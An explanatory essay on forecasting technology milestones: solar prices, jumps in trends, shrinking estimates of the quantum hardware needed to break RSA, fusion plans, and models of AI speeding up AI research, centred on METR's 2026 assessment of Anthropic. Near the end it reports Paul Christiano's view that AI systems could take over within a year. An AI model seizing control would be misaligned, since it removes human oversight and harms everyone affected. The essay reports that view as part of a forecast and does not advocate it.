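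Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out why the band widens. They treated each year's change in the logarithm of cost as a constant trend plus a random shock, and assumed that later years don't undo the shocks. If $K$ is the typical size of a shock and the forecaster has measured the trend over $m$ years, the typical error of a forecast $\tau$ years ahead is roughly

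$$K\sqrt{\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}}$$

The $\tau$ term under the square root comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The $\tau^2/m$ term comes from error in measuring the trend, and it grows faster because a mistake about the yearly rate adds to the forecast error every year. The two terms are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the data, so they are equal at five years with five years of data and at 33 years with 33 years of data.

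They checked the formula with more than 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies, looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the forecast horizon at the predicted rate, but the mean squared error was about twice what the formula gave, because years of unusually fast or slow progress tended to be followed by similar years. Allowing for this made the formula fit at nearly every horizon. At the longest horizons, progress was slightly slower than forecast.

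The test is biased in the method's favour because Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 that had not clearly become cheaper over the whole record. One of these was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster in the 1960s could not have known which new energy source would become cheaper. The measured error bands therefore describe trends that continued, and a forecaster should add some chance that the trend stops.

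A trend is an even weaker guide to things nobody measured. Fisher and Severini describe how the historian Henry Adams noticed in 1904 that coal output kept doubling, and extended the pattern into a law for technology and then for human thought. He predicted that by 2025 at the latest, progress would look like "a straight line to infinity".

### From a band of costs to a range of dates

In 2013 a solar module cost $0.82 for each watt it could generate in full sunlight. The price had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980, with yearly shocks of about 15%. Farmer and Lafond's full formula, with its allowance for runs of good and bad years, gives these forecasts in 2013 dollars:

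| Year | Central forecast per watt | Range with a two-thirds chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.74 | $0.64 to $0.86 |
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.31 to $0.80 |
| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.15 to $0.62 |
| 2033 | $0.11 | $0.03 to $0.35 |

Suppose the milestone is a price of $0.20 per watt, about a quarter of the 2013 price. According to the formula, the chance that the price is below this target passes 10% in 2020, 50% in 2027 and 90% in 2051.

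The range of dates is 31 years wide, even though the trend had been fairly steady for three decades and the target was only a factor of four away. The range is also lopsided, because faster progress than expected would bring the date forward by a few years, while a trend much slower than 10% a year would delay it by decades. The 90% date is less reliable than the others because it lies well beyond the 20 years over which Farmer and Lafond tested the method. The price could also dip below $0.20 and rise again, so the chance that it has reached the target at least once by a given year is somewhat higher than these figures.

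A fast trend predicts milestone dates more accurately than a slow one, even if it is less regular. For solar modules, a typical yearly shock is one and a half times the yearly improvement, so one bad year delays the milestone by about 18 months. Transistor costs had larger shocks but fell five times as fast, so a typical shock moved the date by only about six months. This may be one reason old forecasts about computing were more accurate than those about other fields.

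### How often trends jump

Random shocks of the usual size don't account for a breakthrough that brings decades of progress at once. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated substantially in 2020, looked for such jumps in 38 historical trends. It measured each jump by how many years ahead of the past trend the new level arrived. For example, if ships had been growing by two units a year and then grew by 200 units in five years, they would have made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

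Twelve of the 38 trends had at least one jump of more than a century of progress that stood out clearly from the earlier trend. On average, each trend had about one such jump every thousand years, which gives a 2% chance of one during a 20-year forecast. This is probably too high for an ordinary trend, because the researchers chose trends they suspected had jumps. Jumps of ten years or more were more common. Twenty of the trends had at least one, though many of these jumps were in records too patchy to show a clear trend.

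Some of the jumps came from steady progress that crossed a threshold. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the example of the fastest way to cross the Atlantic. Ocean liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years. Aeroplane speeds were rising more quickly, but aeroplanes couldn't set the record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When Alcock and Brown managed this in 1919, the record speed rose about fourfold at once. Past crossing speeds gave no warning of this jump, but a forecaster who also plotted the range of aeroplanes might have predicted it.

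Whether there is a jump also depends on the choice of measure. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, took 16 hours to send 98 words, while the fastest ships took over a week to cross. This was an enormous jump for short messages, but Grace calculates that a ship would still have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words.

Smaller steps are normal. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, used 1.74 million records of electronic components from two distributors' catalogues. For each of 29 capabilities, such as the speed of a memory chip, they tracked the level that only the best 1% of products reached, and counted a rise of about 26% or more as a substantial advance. Of the 63 bursts they found, 49 lasted a single year. On average, 79% of the improvement over the three years starting with an advance came in the first year.

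They then tried to predict the advances in a larger set of 204 capabilities. A simple model that used only the history of the best products predicted better than one that also used twenty facts about the market, such as how many manufacturers were competing. When the larger model put the chance of an advance between 20% and 30%, the advance happened only 11% of the time. The catalogues record when companies put components on sale, not when engineers first made them work, so some of the unevenness may come from the timing of product launches.

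Steps like these matter most for near targets. Suppose a capability improves by 5% a year on average, but in jumps of 28% every five years. A target 5% above the present level could be reached next year or in five years, and the average rate barely helps predict which. A target ten times the present level is about 47 years away, and the steps change that by only a few years.

### Breaking RSA: when the target moves

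A target price for solar power stays fixed, but researchers change some other targets while engineers are working towards them. RSA encryption, which protects much of the internet's traffic, relies on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a very large number, usually 2,048 binary digits long. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a quantum computer could find them efficiently. The milestone is the first quantum computer able to factor a number of that size, so a forecaster has to know how large the computer must be.

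Quantum computers store information in qubits, which make frequent errors. Engineers plan to correct these by combining many physical qubits into one reliable "logical" qubit. Sevilla and Riedel (2020), in *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing*, estimated that if each operation on two qubits goes wrong with probability $p$, the number of physical qubits needed for one logical qubit is

$$\left[\frac{4\log\left(\sqrt{10}\,p/10^{-18}\right)}{\log\left(10^{-2}/p\right)} + 1\right]^2$$

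They set the target at 4,100 logical qubits. The formula then gives these totals:

| Error rate per operation | Physical qubits needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 190 million |
| 0.1% | 16 million |
| 0.01% | 3.7 million |

As the error rate approaches 1%, the number of qubits needed goes to infinity, so a chart of qubit numbers alone can be misleading. Google's Sycamore chip of 2019 had 53 working qubits and an error rate of about 0.6%, and its Willow chip of 2024 had 105 and about 0.3%. By this formula, the lower error rate cut the number of qubits needed almost sixfold, while the number on the chip only doubled.

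Sevilla and Riedel extended the trends in qubit numbers and error rates, and estimated a less than 5% chance that a quantum computer able to break RSA would exist before 2039. They considered their assumptions about hardware optimistic. In an earlier survey that they cite, half of the experts thought such a machine likely by 2035.

Their forecast assumed that the number of qubits required would stay fixed, but estimates of that number soon fell. Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, estimated that factoring a 2048-bit RSA integer would take 20 million physical qubits. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, made the same assumptions about the hardware, including an error rate of 0.1%, and estimated that it would take fewer than a million, although the calculation would run for up to a week.

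Much of the reduction came from a method that Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher published in 2024, which does the arithmetic approximately, using only small numbers. People had widely assumed that a quantum computer needed at least 2,048 logical qubits to work with 2,048-bit numbers. The 2024 method needed about two trillion basic operations, hundreds of times more than before, which made it look impractical. Gidney cut the number of operations by a factor of more than 100, and also used newer ways to store idle qubits compactly and to prepare the special states that some operations consume. His design needs about 1,400 logical qubits, a third of the number in Sevilla and Riedel's target.

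In 2019 the estimated requirement was about 380,000 times the size of Google's chip, and by 2025 it was less than 10,000 times the size of the newer chip. Better algorithms and error correction accounted for a factor of 20 in this roughly 40-fold reduction, so a forecaster who followed only the hardware would have missed most of the progress.

The estimates of 2026 look like another collapse, but most of the fall comes from assuming different machines. Webster, Berent and colleagues (2026), in *The Pinnacle Architecture*, assume that engineers can connect qubits that are far apart on the chip. Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, use a special kind of qubit and assume that one of the two main types of error never happens. Sharma and Lau (2026), in *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, keep Gidney's hardware model. Their results compare as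 follows:

| Date of estimate | Physical qubits | Running time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | Flat grid, neighbours connected |
| 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week | Same |
| November 2026 | 997,192 | 2.7 days | Same |
| February 2026 | Under 100,000 | About a month | Long-range connections |
| October 2026 | About 23,000 | 3.1 days | Cat qubits |

Among estimates that assume the same hardware, the number of qubits hardly changed between 2025 and late 2026, although the running time fell. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) argues that estimates should be compared only if they assume similar hardware. It notes that nobody has shown that superconducting chips can have the connections the Pinnacle design requires, and that such chips might be harder to make well than much larger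 ordinary ones.

The number of qubits needed to break RSA depends on how long the computation is allowed to take, so a useful milestone for RSA has to include a time limit. Webster and colleagues calculate that their machine could break RSA in a month with under 100,000 qubits, in a day with 400,000 or in eight hours with a million. Sharma and Lau estimate that their method would take 29 years on one proposed machine made of neutral atoms, which perform each operation much more slowly.

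If the number of qubits of a given quality doubles every two years, a twentyfold cut in the number required brings the date forward by almost nine years. A few good ideas produced most of the drop in the requirement from 2019 to 2025, so it would be a mistake to assume that it will keep falling at that rate. But holding the requirement fixed means assuming that no more such ideas will be found.

AI systems now do some of this work. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis*, used language models to search for sequences of operations that use fewer resources, and Sharma and Lau developed their method with a team of AI agents. How fast the target moves therefore depends on research effort, which trend extrapolation leaves out.

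Forecasters may also learn less from now on about how many qubits are needed to break encryption. Babbush and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, estimated that breaking the encryption used by Bitcoin would take fewer than half a million qubits on ordinary superconducting hardware. They kept the method secret and published only the estimate and a mathematical proof that they had the method. Groups that want to use such an attack have good reason not to publish even the estimate.

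### Fusion: a forecast with a price attached

Fusion power would generate electricity by joining light atomic nuclei, as the sun does. In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration published a plan for reaching a demonstration power plant, with a separate date for each of five levels of funding:

| Level of effort | Demonstration plant |
|---|---|
| Maximum effective | 1990 |
| Accelerated | 1993 |
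| Aggressive | 1998 |
| Moderate | 2005 |
| Lowest | Possibly never |

The American government never paid for the faster programmes. Adjusted for inflation, its spending on this kind of fusion peaked around 1980 and eventually fell below even the lowest level in the plan. The absence of a plant in 1990 or 2005 is therefore not a fair test of those dates, though people often quote them as examples of failed optimism. The last forecast was the one that applied, and so far it has been right.

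That doesn't show the money would have been enough. ITER, a much larger international experiment under construction in France, has received many billions of dollars. Its first plasma was originally due in 2016, but in 2024 its managers proposed starting research in 2034 and using the full fusion fuel in 2039. Engineering problems and the difficulty of coordinating many countries delayed it, and the American plan might have met similar trouble at any budget.

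Physicists did make steady progress on a measure of their own. Fusion happens in a plasma, a hot gas, and sustains itself only if the product of the plasma's density, temperature and confinement time (how long it keeps its heat) reaches about $3 \times 10^{21}$ kiloelectronvolt-seconds per cubic metre. In the best tokamaks, ring-shaped machines that hold the plasma with magnets, this product rose more than a thousandfold between the late 1960s and the 1990s, when Japan's JT-60U reached about $1.5 \times 10^{21}$, half of what was needed.

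A thousandfold rise in under thirty years means a doubling about every three years, so a forecaster extending the trend would have expected the last factor of two by about 2000. Instead, the tokamak record stood for decades. The trend had depended on a series of ever larger experiments, and it stalled when ITER, the next machine governments had chosen to build, was late.

Researchers passed a related threshold with a different method in December 2022, when the National Ignition Facility in California fired lasers carrying 2.05 megajoules at a fuel pellet, which released 3.15 megajoules. By April 2025 its best shot had released 8.6 megajoules. The lasers draw roughly 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot, and the facility does not generate electricity. The 2022 shot met the milestone of getting more energy out of the fuel than the lasers put in, but a forecast of a working power plant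 also has to allow for the time needed to develop efficient lasers, rapid firing, and materials that can survive for years beside the reaction. The plasma measurements don't indicate how long those will take.

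## Models of AI research and how they fared in 2026

Trend extrapolation leaves out research effort, which is especially risky for AI because AI systems now do much of the research that improves AI. If they speed up that research, better systems arrive sooner and speed it up further. Several forecasters have modelled this loop. In November 2026, an outside assessment of the AI company Anthropic allowed a first real check of one of these models, the AI Futures Model. Research had apparently sped up far more than the modellers had thought likely.

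### Computing power as the measure of distance

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the speed of computers with that of the brain and predicted human-level AI by 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. He considered the computing power needed to run a system as capable as a brain, whereas Ajeya Cotra, in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train one.

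Cotra treated better software as extra computation. If a new method trains an equally capable system with half the computation, adopting it is as good as buying twice as many computers. Effective compute is training computation multiplied by software efficiency. Cotra estimated how much effective compute human-level AI would need, forecast how fast the supply would grow, and got a median date of 2050.

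Her forecasts of spending and hardware prices held up well. But she expected software efficiency to rise by about 30% a year, and it rose by about 200%. Over five years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by 3.7 and the second by 243.

Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model added a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. He split the research into many tasks and guessed how much more effective compute it would take to get from AI that can do 20% of them to AI that can do them all. As AI takes over more tasks, research effort rises. A research production equation converts this effort into better software, which raises effective compute and lets AI do still more tasks. With Davidson's inputs, the model gave 2040 for AGI. GATE, Epoch AI's 2025 model, has a similar loop and gave 2034 with its median inputs.

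Forecasters later put newer data into Davidson's model without changing its equations, and its forecast moved to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The older inputs alone had made the original forecast up to about ten years later than the updated one.

### Inside the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project published its model in December 2025. The model uses results from tests of AI systems instead of the comparison with the brain, and it splits research into parts that AI can improve separately.

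Programmers, human or AI, supply coding labour. They need computing power to try out their ideas, which the modellers call experiment compute to distinguish it from the computation that trains the finished product. Coding labour, $L$, and experiment compute, $C$, together determine how many experiments a company can run. The value of those experiments depends on research taste, $T$, which is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from the results. Effective research effort is therefore

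$$T \times F(L, C)$$

where $F$ gives the number of experiments. The effort raises software efficiency, again through a research production equation, and multiplying by training computation gives effective compute. When effective compute reaches a set requirement, the model has produced an Automated Coder, which can replace a company's programmers. Better AI also raises $L$ and $T$, which closes the loop.

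Suppose AI makes coding four times as fast, experiment compute stays the same, and $F$ is $\sqrt{LC}$. The company can then run twice as many experiments. If AI also helps it choose experiments that are 1.5 times as valuable on average, effective effort triples, and software at first improves three times as fast. Suppose software previously supplied half of the growth in effective compute, and bigger training runs supplied the other half and still grow at the same rate. Overall progress then doubles, because $0.5 \times 3 + 0.5 = 2$.

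In this model, a shortage of computers for testing code soon limits the gains from faster coding, but not the gains from better research taste. The modellers think that a top researcher gets about four times as much out of the same computers as a median one, so an AI with a top researcher's taste could quadruple the progress of a company of median researchers without more chips.

Such an AI is the next milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. A company would then rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. What follows depends on whether taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. In some simulations, AI far surpasses human ability within months, and in others progress fizzles out until companies build more computers.

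With median inputs, the December 2025 model put full automation of coding in about 2032. The group's previous model, used for *AI 2027*, had given 2027 or 2028. Most of the delay came from changes to the model rather than new evidence. The most important change was a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding.

### Can labour replace computing power?

If AI supplies ten times as much labour and the number of computers stays the same, does research go ten times as fast, or hardly any faster? Economists often describe such cases with an equation in which one number, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input replaces another. With equal weights on labour and computing power, it is

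$$F = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}C^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

and the elasticity is $1/(1-\rho)$. At an elasticity of exactly 1, the equation becomes the square root in the example above. The number of experiments rises by these factors if computing power stays fixed:

| Elasticity | Ten times the labour | A hundred times the labour | Most that labour alone can do |
|---|---|---|---|
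| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, even a limitless supply of AI programmers could only double the number of experiments.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power with data from four leading AI companies, and got opposite answers from two versions of the equation. In the simpler version, labour replaced computing power easily. The other version accounted for the growing size of the best models, which means a full-scale experiment needs more computing power every year, and in it labour could barely replace computing power. Which version is right depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Some improvements only show up in very large models, and extra programmers can't find those without more computing power.

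### Task length and coding speed

A model of this kind also needs an estimate of the effective compute at which AI can do all of a company's coding. In December 2025 the modellers based theirs on a measurement by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. METR measures how long human experts take on a range of software tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. It calls this length the system's time horizon.

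Time horizons used to double about every seven months, or roughly triple every year. After METR updated its figures in early 2026, the forum essay *METR Time Horizons* put current growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months. The essay forecast a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once training by trial and error took up a sizeable share of computing spending and could no longer expand so quickly.

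A working year is about 250 times as long as a working day, so going from day-long tasks to year-long tasks takes about eight doublings. That would take more than four and a half years at the old rate and under two and a half at the new one. But nobody knows whether a year is the right target. An AI that could do any year-long task might still be unable to run a project, or month-long tasks might be enough. Growth in the time horizon could also speed up on its own, since an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon.

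By August 2026 the modellers preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. In the simplest version, the speedup is $u$ today, and its excess over 1 doubles every $d$ months. After $t$ months it is

$$1 + (u-1)\,2^{t/d}$$

Kokotajlo's median inputs were a speedup of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an Automated Coder at a speedup of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. From August 2026, that leads to May 2028. If the Automated Coder needs a speedup of 32, as the full model implies, the wait is less than four months longer. The other two inputs matter more:

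| Speedup now | Doubling time of the excess | Months until the speedup is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 21 |
| 4 | 5 months | 13 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 44 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 15 |
| 2 | 7 months | 30 |

All of the starting values in the table have some support. The 1.04 is the low end of the 1.04 to 1.2 range from an experiment that METR began in August 2025. METR (2026) considers these results unreliable and probably too low, because many developers refused to take part if it meant doing some of their work without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour also changed who volunteered. The 4 is the average answer in an April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff. METR (2026) had little confidence in an earlier Anthropic survey of this kind, which had few respondents and coarse questions, and cited its own evidence that people judge such speedups badly.

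Estimates from other evidence fall in between. *My picture of the present in AI*, a spring 2026 essay, estimated an engineering speedup of 1.4 at OpenAI and Anthropic at the start of the year and 1.6 a few months later. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so he tried several economic models of how researchers divide their time, and all of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. He assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before, and some of his colleagues at METR disagreed with his conclusion.

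The doubling time is just as uncertain. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI tools had made their work worth 1.3 times as much in March 2025 and twice as much a year later, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. The first two estimates imply that the gain above 1 had a doubling time of about seven months. The forecast implies a doubling time of 20 months, so respondents expected a marked slowdown.

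The modellers' third measure was revenue, on the theory that customers pay for what AI can do. Todd points out a problem with it in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, their combined revenue grows faster even if neither company's growth rate increases.

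All three yardsticks gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date for an Automated Coder, which made him somewhat more confident.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

All these estimates concern individual programmers or researchers. The loop in the model depends on how fast AI is improving, and the best evidence on that is inside the companies. METR worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks before publishing *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models free of charge for the analysis. METR's staff saw scores for unreleased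 models but did not try those models.

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about how the difficulty of test questions varies gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

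*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the public models alone could be read as a single jump when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, with no change in pace before or after. The scores of the unreleased models looked more like a lasting increase in pace, which would keep bringing later milestones closer rather than moving them forward once by a fixed amount.

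When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, in which case some of the acceleration never happened. Alternatively, METR said, other developers may tune their models to the tests more than Anthropic does, which would make them a poor standard of comparison.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, while other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

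The 80% figure is the weakest number in the assessment, and the later forecasts depend on it. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, and now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. In informal Slack polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work.

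Outsiders can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to remove anything confidential and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR was free to say where material was missing, and it acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

There is some reason to trust that judgment over the company's public statements. In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's models had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold by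 July.

### From twice the pace to a forecast of 2027

Lifland and colleagues published new forecasts five days after the assessment. They took it to mean that AI was making Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, a factor they call the AI-attributable acceleration. A simple way to get a figure of that size is to give AI 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale:

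$$2^{0.8} \approx 1.7$$

In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November below 4%. The group had also judged that the world was moving only 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. On this one measure, the world was now five months ahead of the scenario.

The size of the surprise depends heavily on which of METR's numbers one uses. If progress had sped up by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2, the same calculation would give an AI-attributable acceleration of 1.3, the top of the 1.15 to 1.3 range that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected for the year. A factor of 3 would give an acceleration of 2.4.

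An acceleration of 1.7 implies a much larger speedup for the researchers. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how large it would be if progress had fully doubled. Training computation grew no faster than before, so software must supply all the extra progress. If software used to supply between half and two thirds of the total, it must now improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times, since some of the acceleration may have other causes. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, as in the square-root equation, labour must have risen by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Improvements also get harder to find as they accumulate, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more labour, and her final estimate is an increase of about 10 times.

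Her result of 10 is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff gave in their polls, which is mildly reassuring, but it is sensitive to the equation. If better taste made each experiment worth 1.5 times as much, the first step from 3 times the software progress would need four times the labour instead of nine.

The forecasters then tried several ways of getting a date for the Superhuman AI Researcher:

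| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speedup that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated each research task | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speedup per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the model's runs that match a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

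They expected this milestone to arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of reaching it by the end of 2028, which was the earliest forecast among them.

Most of these dates are close together, but nearly all of them are based on Anthropic's figures or METR's interpretation of them, so they are not independent. Kokotajlo's three measures also agreed in August, but he changed his forecasts within three months.

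The forecasters got the earliest date by running the existing model many times with different inputs and keeping only the runs in which the acceleration in November 2026 matched METR's estimate. When they also required an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months was slower than in most of the runs they had kept. The model had given this outcome less than a 4% chance, so the runs that reach it mostly use unusual combinations of inputs. If the mistake is in the equations rather than the inputs, filtering selects inputs that compensate for it, and those inputs may give wrong dates from then on.

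Filtering on 1.7 also treats it as known. Suppose the chance of so large an acceleration was 4% beforehand, and that an assessment like METR's would report one 60% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not. After the report, the chance that it is real is

$$\frac{0.04 \times 0.6}{0.04 \times 0.6 + 0.96 \times 0.1} = 20\%$$

A forecaster who thought the August model too cautious and started from 20% would end up at 60%. So someone who trusted the model should have doubted METR's figure.

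Other forecasts also changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, now thought AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz changed his own forecasts only slightly. He pointed out that six weeks earlier, in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5, so forecasters had less excuse for being surprised in November.

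### Why the model was too slow

Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake in both the model's inputs and its structure but reached no firm conclusion. One of their leading candidates concerns coding by AI that falls just short of an Automated Coder. That would fit the model's history, because the December 2025 version forecast later dates than before largely because it assumed less help from AI at this stage.

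They also found that each extra point on the capabilities index must recently have increased research speed by more than the point before. Perhaps an AI that can do 90% of a job still has to wait for a person to do the rest, so most of the time is saved only when AI can do the last few percent too. By Amdahl's law, cutting the share of work that stays at human speed from 10% to 5% doubles the maximum speed.

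Research taste may have improved faster than the forecasters assumed. In the typical run that passed the filter, AI had reached the taste of a median researcher by September 2026. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which Halstead noted in August, had hinted at this. In them, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste on tasks with checkable answers. The forecasting model did not use taste to date the Automated Coder. Halstead also mentioned in August that nobody had updated the forecasting model's data on spending and computing power since December.

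All of these explanations assume that AI increased research effort. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, suggests that the same effort may now produce more progress, for example because training by trial and error turned out to work so well. He argues that the less people attribute the faster pace to AI's labour, the easier they must think AI progress has become.

Davidson also thinks the doubling rules out the strongest claims about computing power. At an elasticity of 0.5, labour alone could at most have doubled the number of experiments, while Cotra's calculation requires software to improve by up to three times. He still thinks a shortage of computing power could limit progress later. Better research taste could also explain the difference without any change in how well labour replaces computers, so the assessment doesn't settle what Whitfill and Wu tried to measure.

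### Reasons to change the forecast less

Anthropic may have been catching up. Brinsa notes that its progress was relatively slow before late 2025, which makes the later increase look larger. A company that improves by 10 points one year and 20 the next has doubled its pace, even if the best model in the world improved by 15 points in both years. A milestone is met when the first company reaches it, so forecasters need to know how fast the leading companies are improving. The acceleration of a company that had been behind overstates how much that pace has changed.

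Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings in an explanatory post, but by 22 November he thought people were changing their forecasts too quickly (*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, 2026). METR had ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but he considers *experiment* compute a likely cause of the acceleration. In the square-root equation, tripling the rate of software improvement takes nine times the labour if experiment compute stays on its old trend, but only three times the labour if experiment compute is three times what that trend would have given. The difference matters for the forecast because AI can supply its own extra labour, while extra computing power has to come from new data centres. METR may have answered this objection, but Anthropic removed METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration.

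The acceleration was also on well-specified tasks, and much of a researcher's work is not well specified. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts of task length with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about AI's work inside their own companies. Naam's estimate of the length of task a model could complete 80% of the time, based on its score on the capabilities index, was 33 times the length OpenAI had found in practice and 41 times the length Google had found. The forecasts in the *AI 2027* scenario were over 100 times both companies' figures.

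A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if real work lagged behind the tests by that much and both kept doubling every three and a half months, the lag would stay at about a year and a half. Naam finds that the lag is growing, because task lengths inside OpenAI rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply. His figures make the straight-line extensions to 2027 less convincing, since an AI has to handle the messy tasks too before a company can do without human researchers. They don't contradict the change of pace that METR measured, which was at a different company and on tasks with clear answers.

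Tadepalli's other objection concerns what comes after the Superhuman AI Researcher. In Lifland and colleagues' model, AI that matches top experts at virtually everything is a later step in the same progression. People who expect a longer wait usually doubt this step. An AI that excels at AI research might still need data from medicine, law or engineering that companies can collect only slowly, and METR studied only AI research. Tadepalli hasn't made up his mind about that argument. But someone who already believed it could accept every number in METR's assessment, expect AI to take over AI research in 2027, and still have no reason to move up their date for AI that matches experts in other fields.
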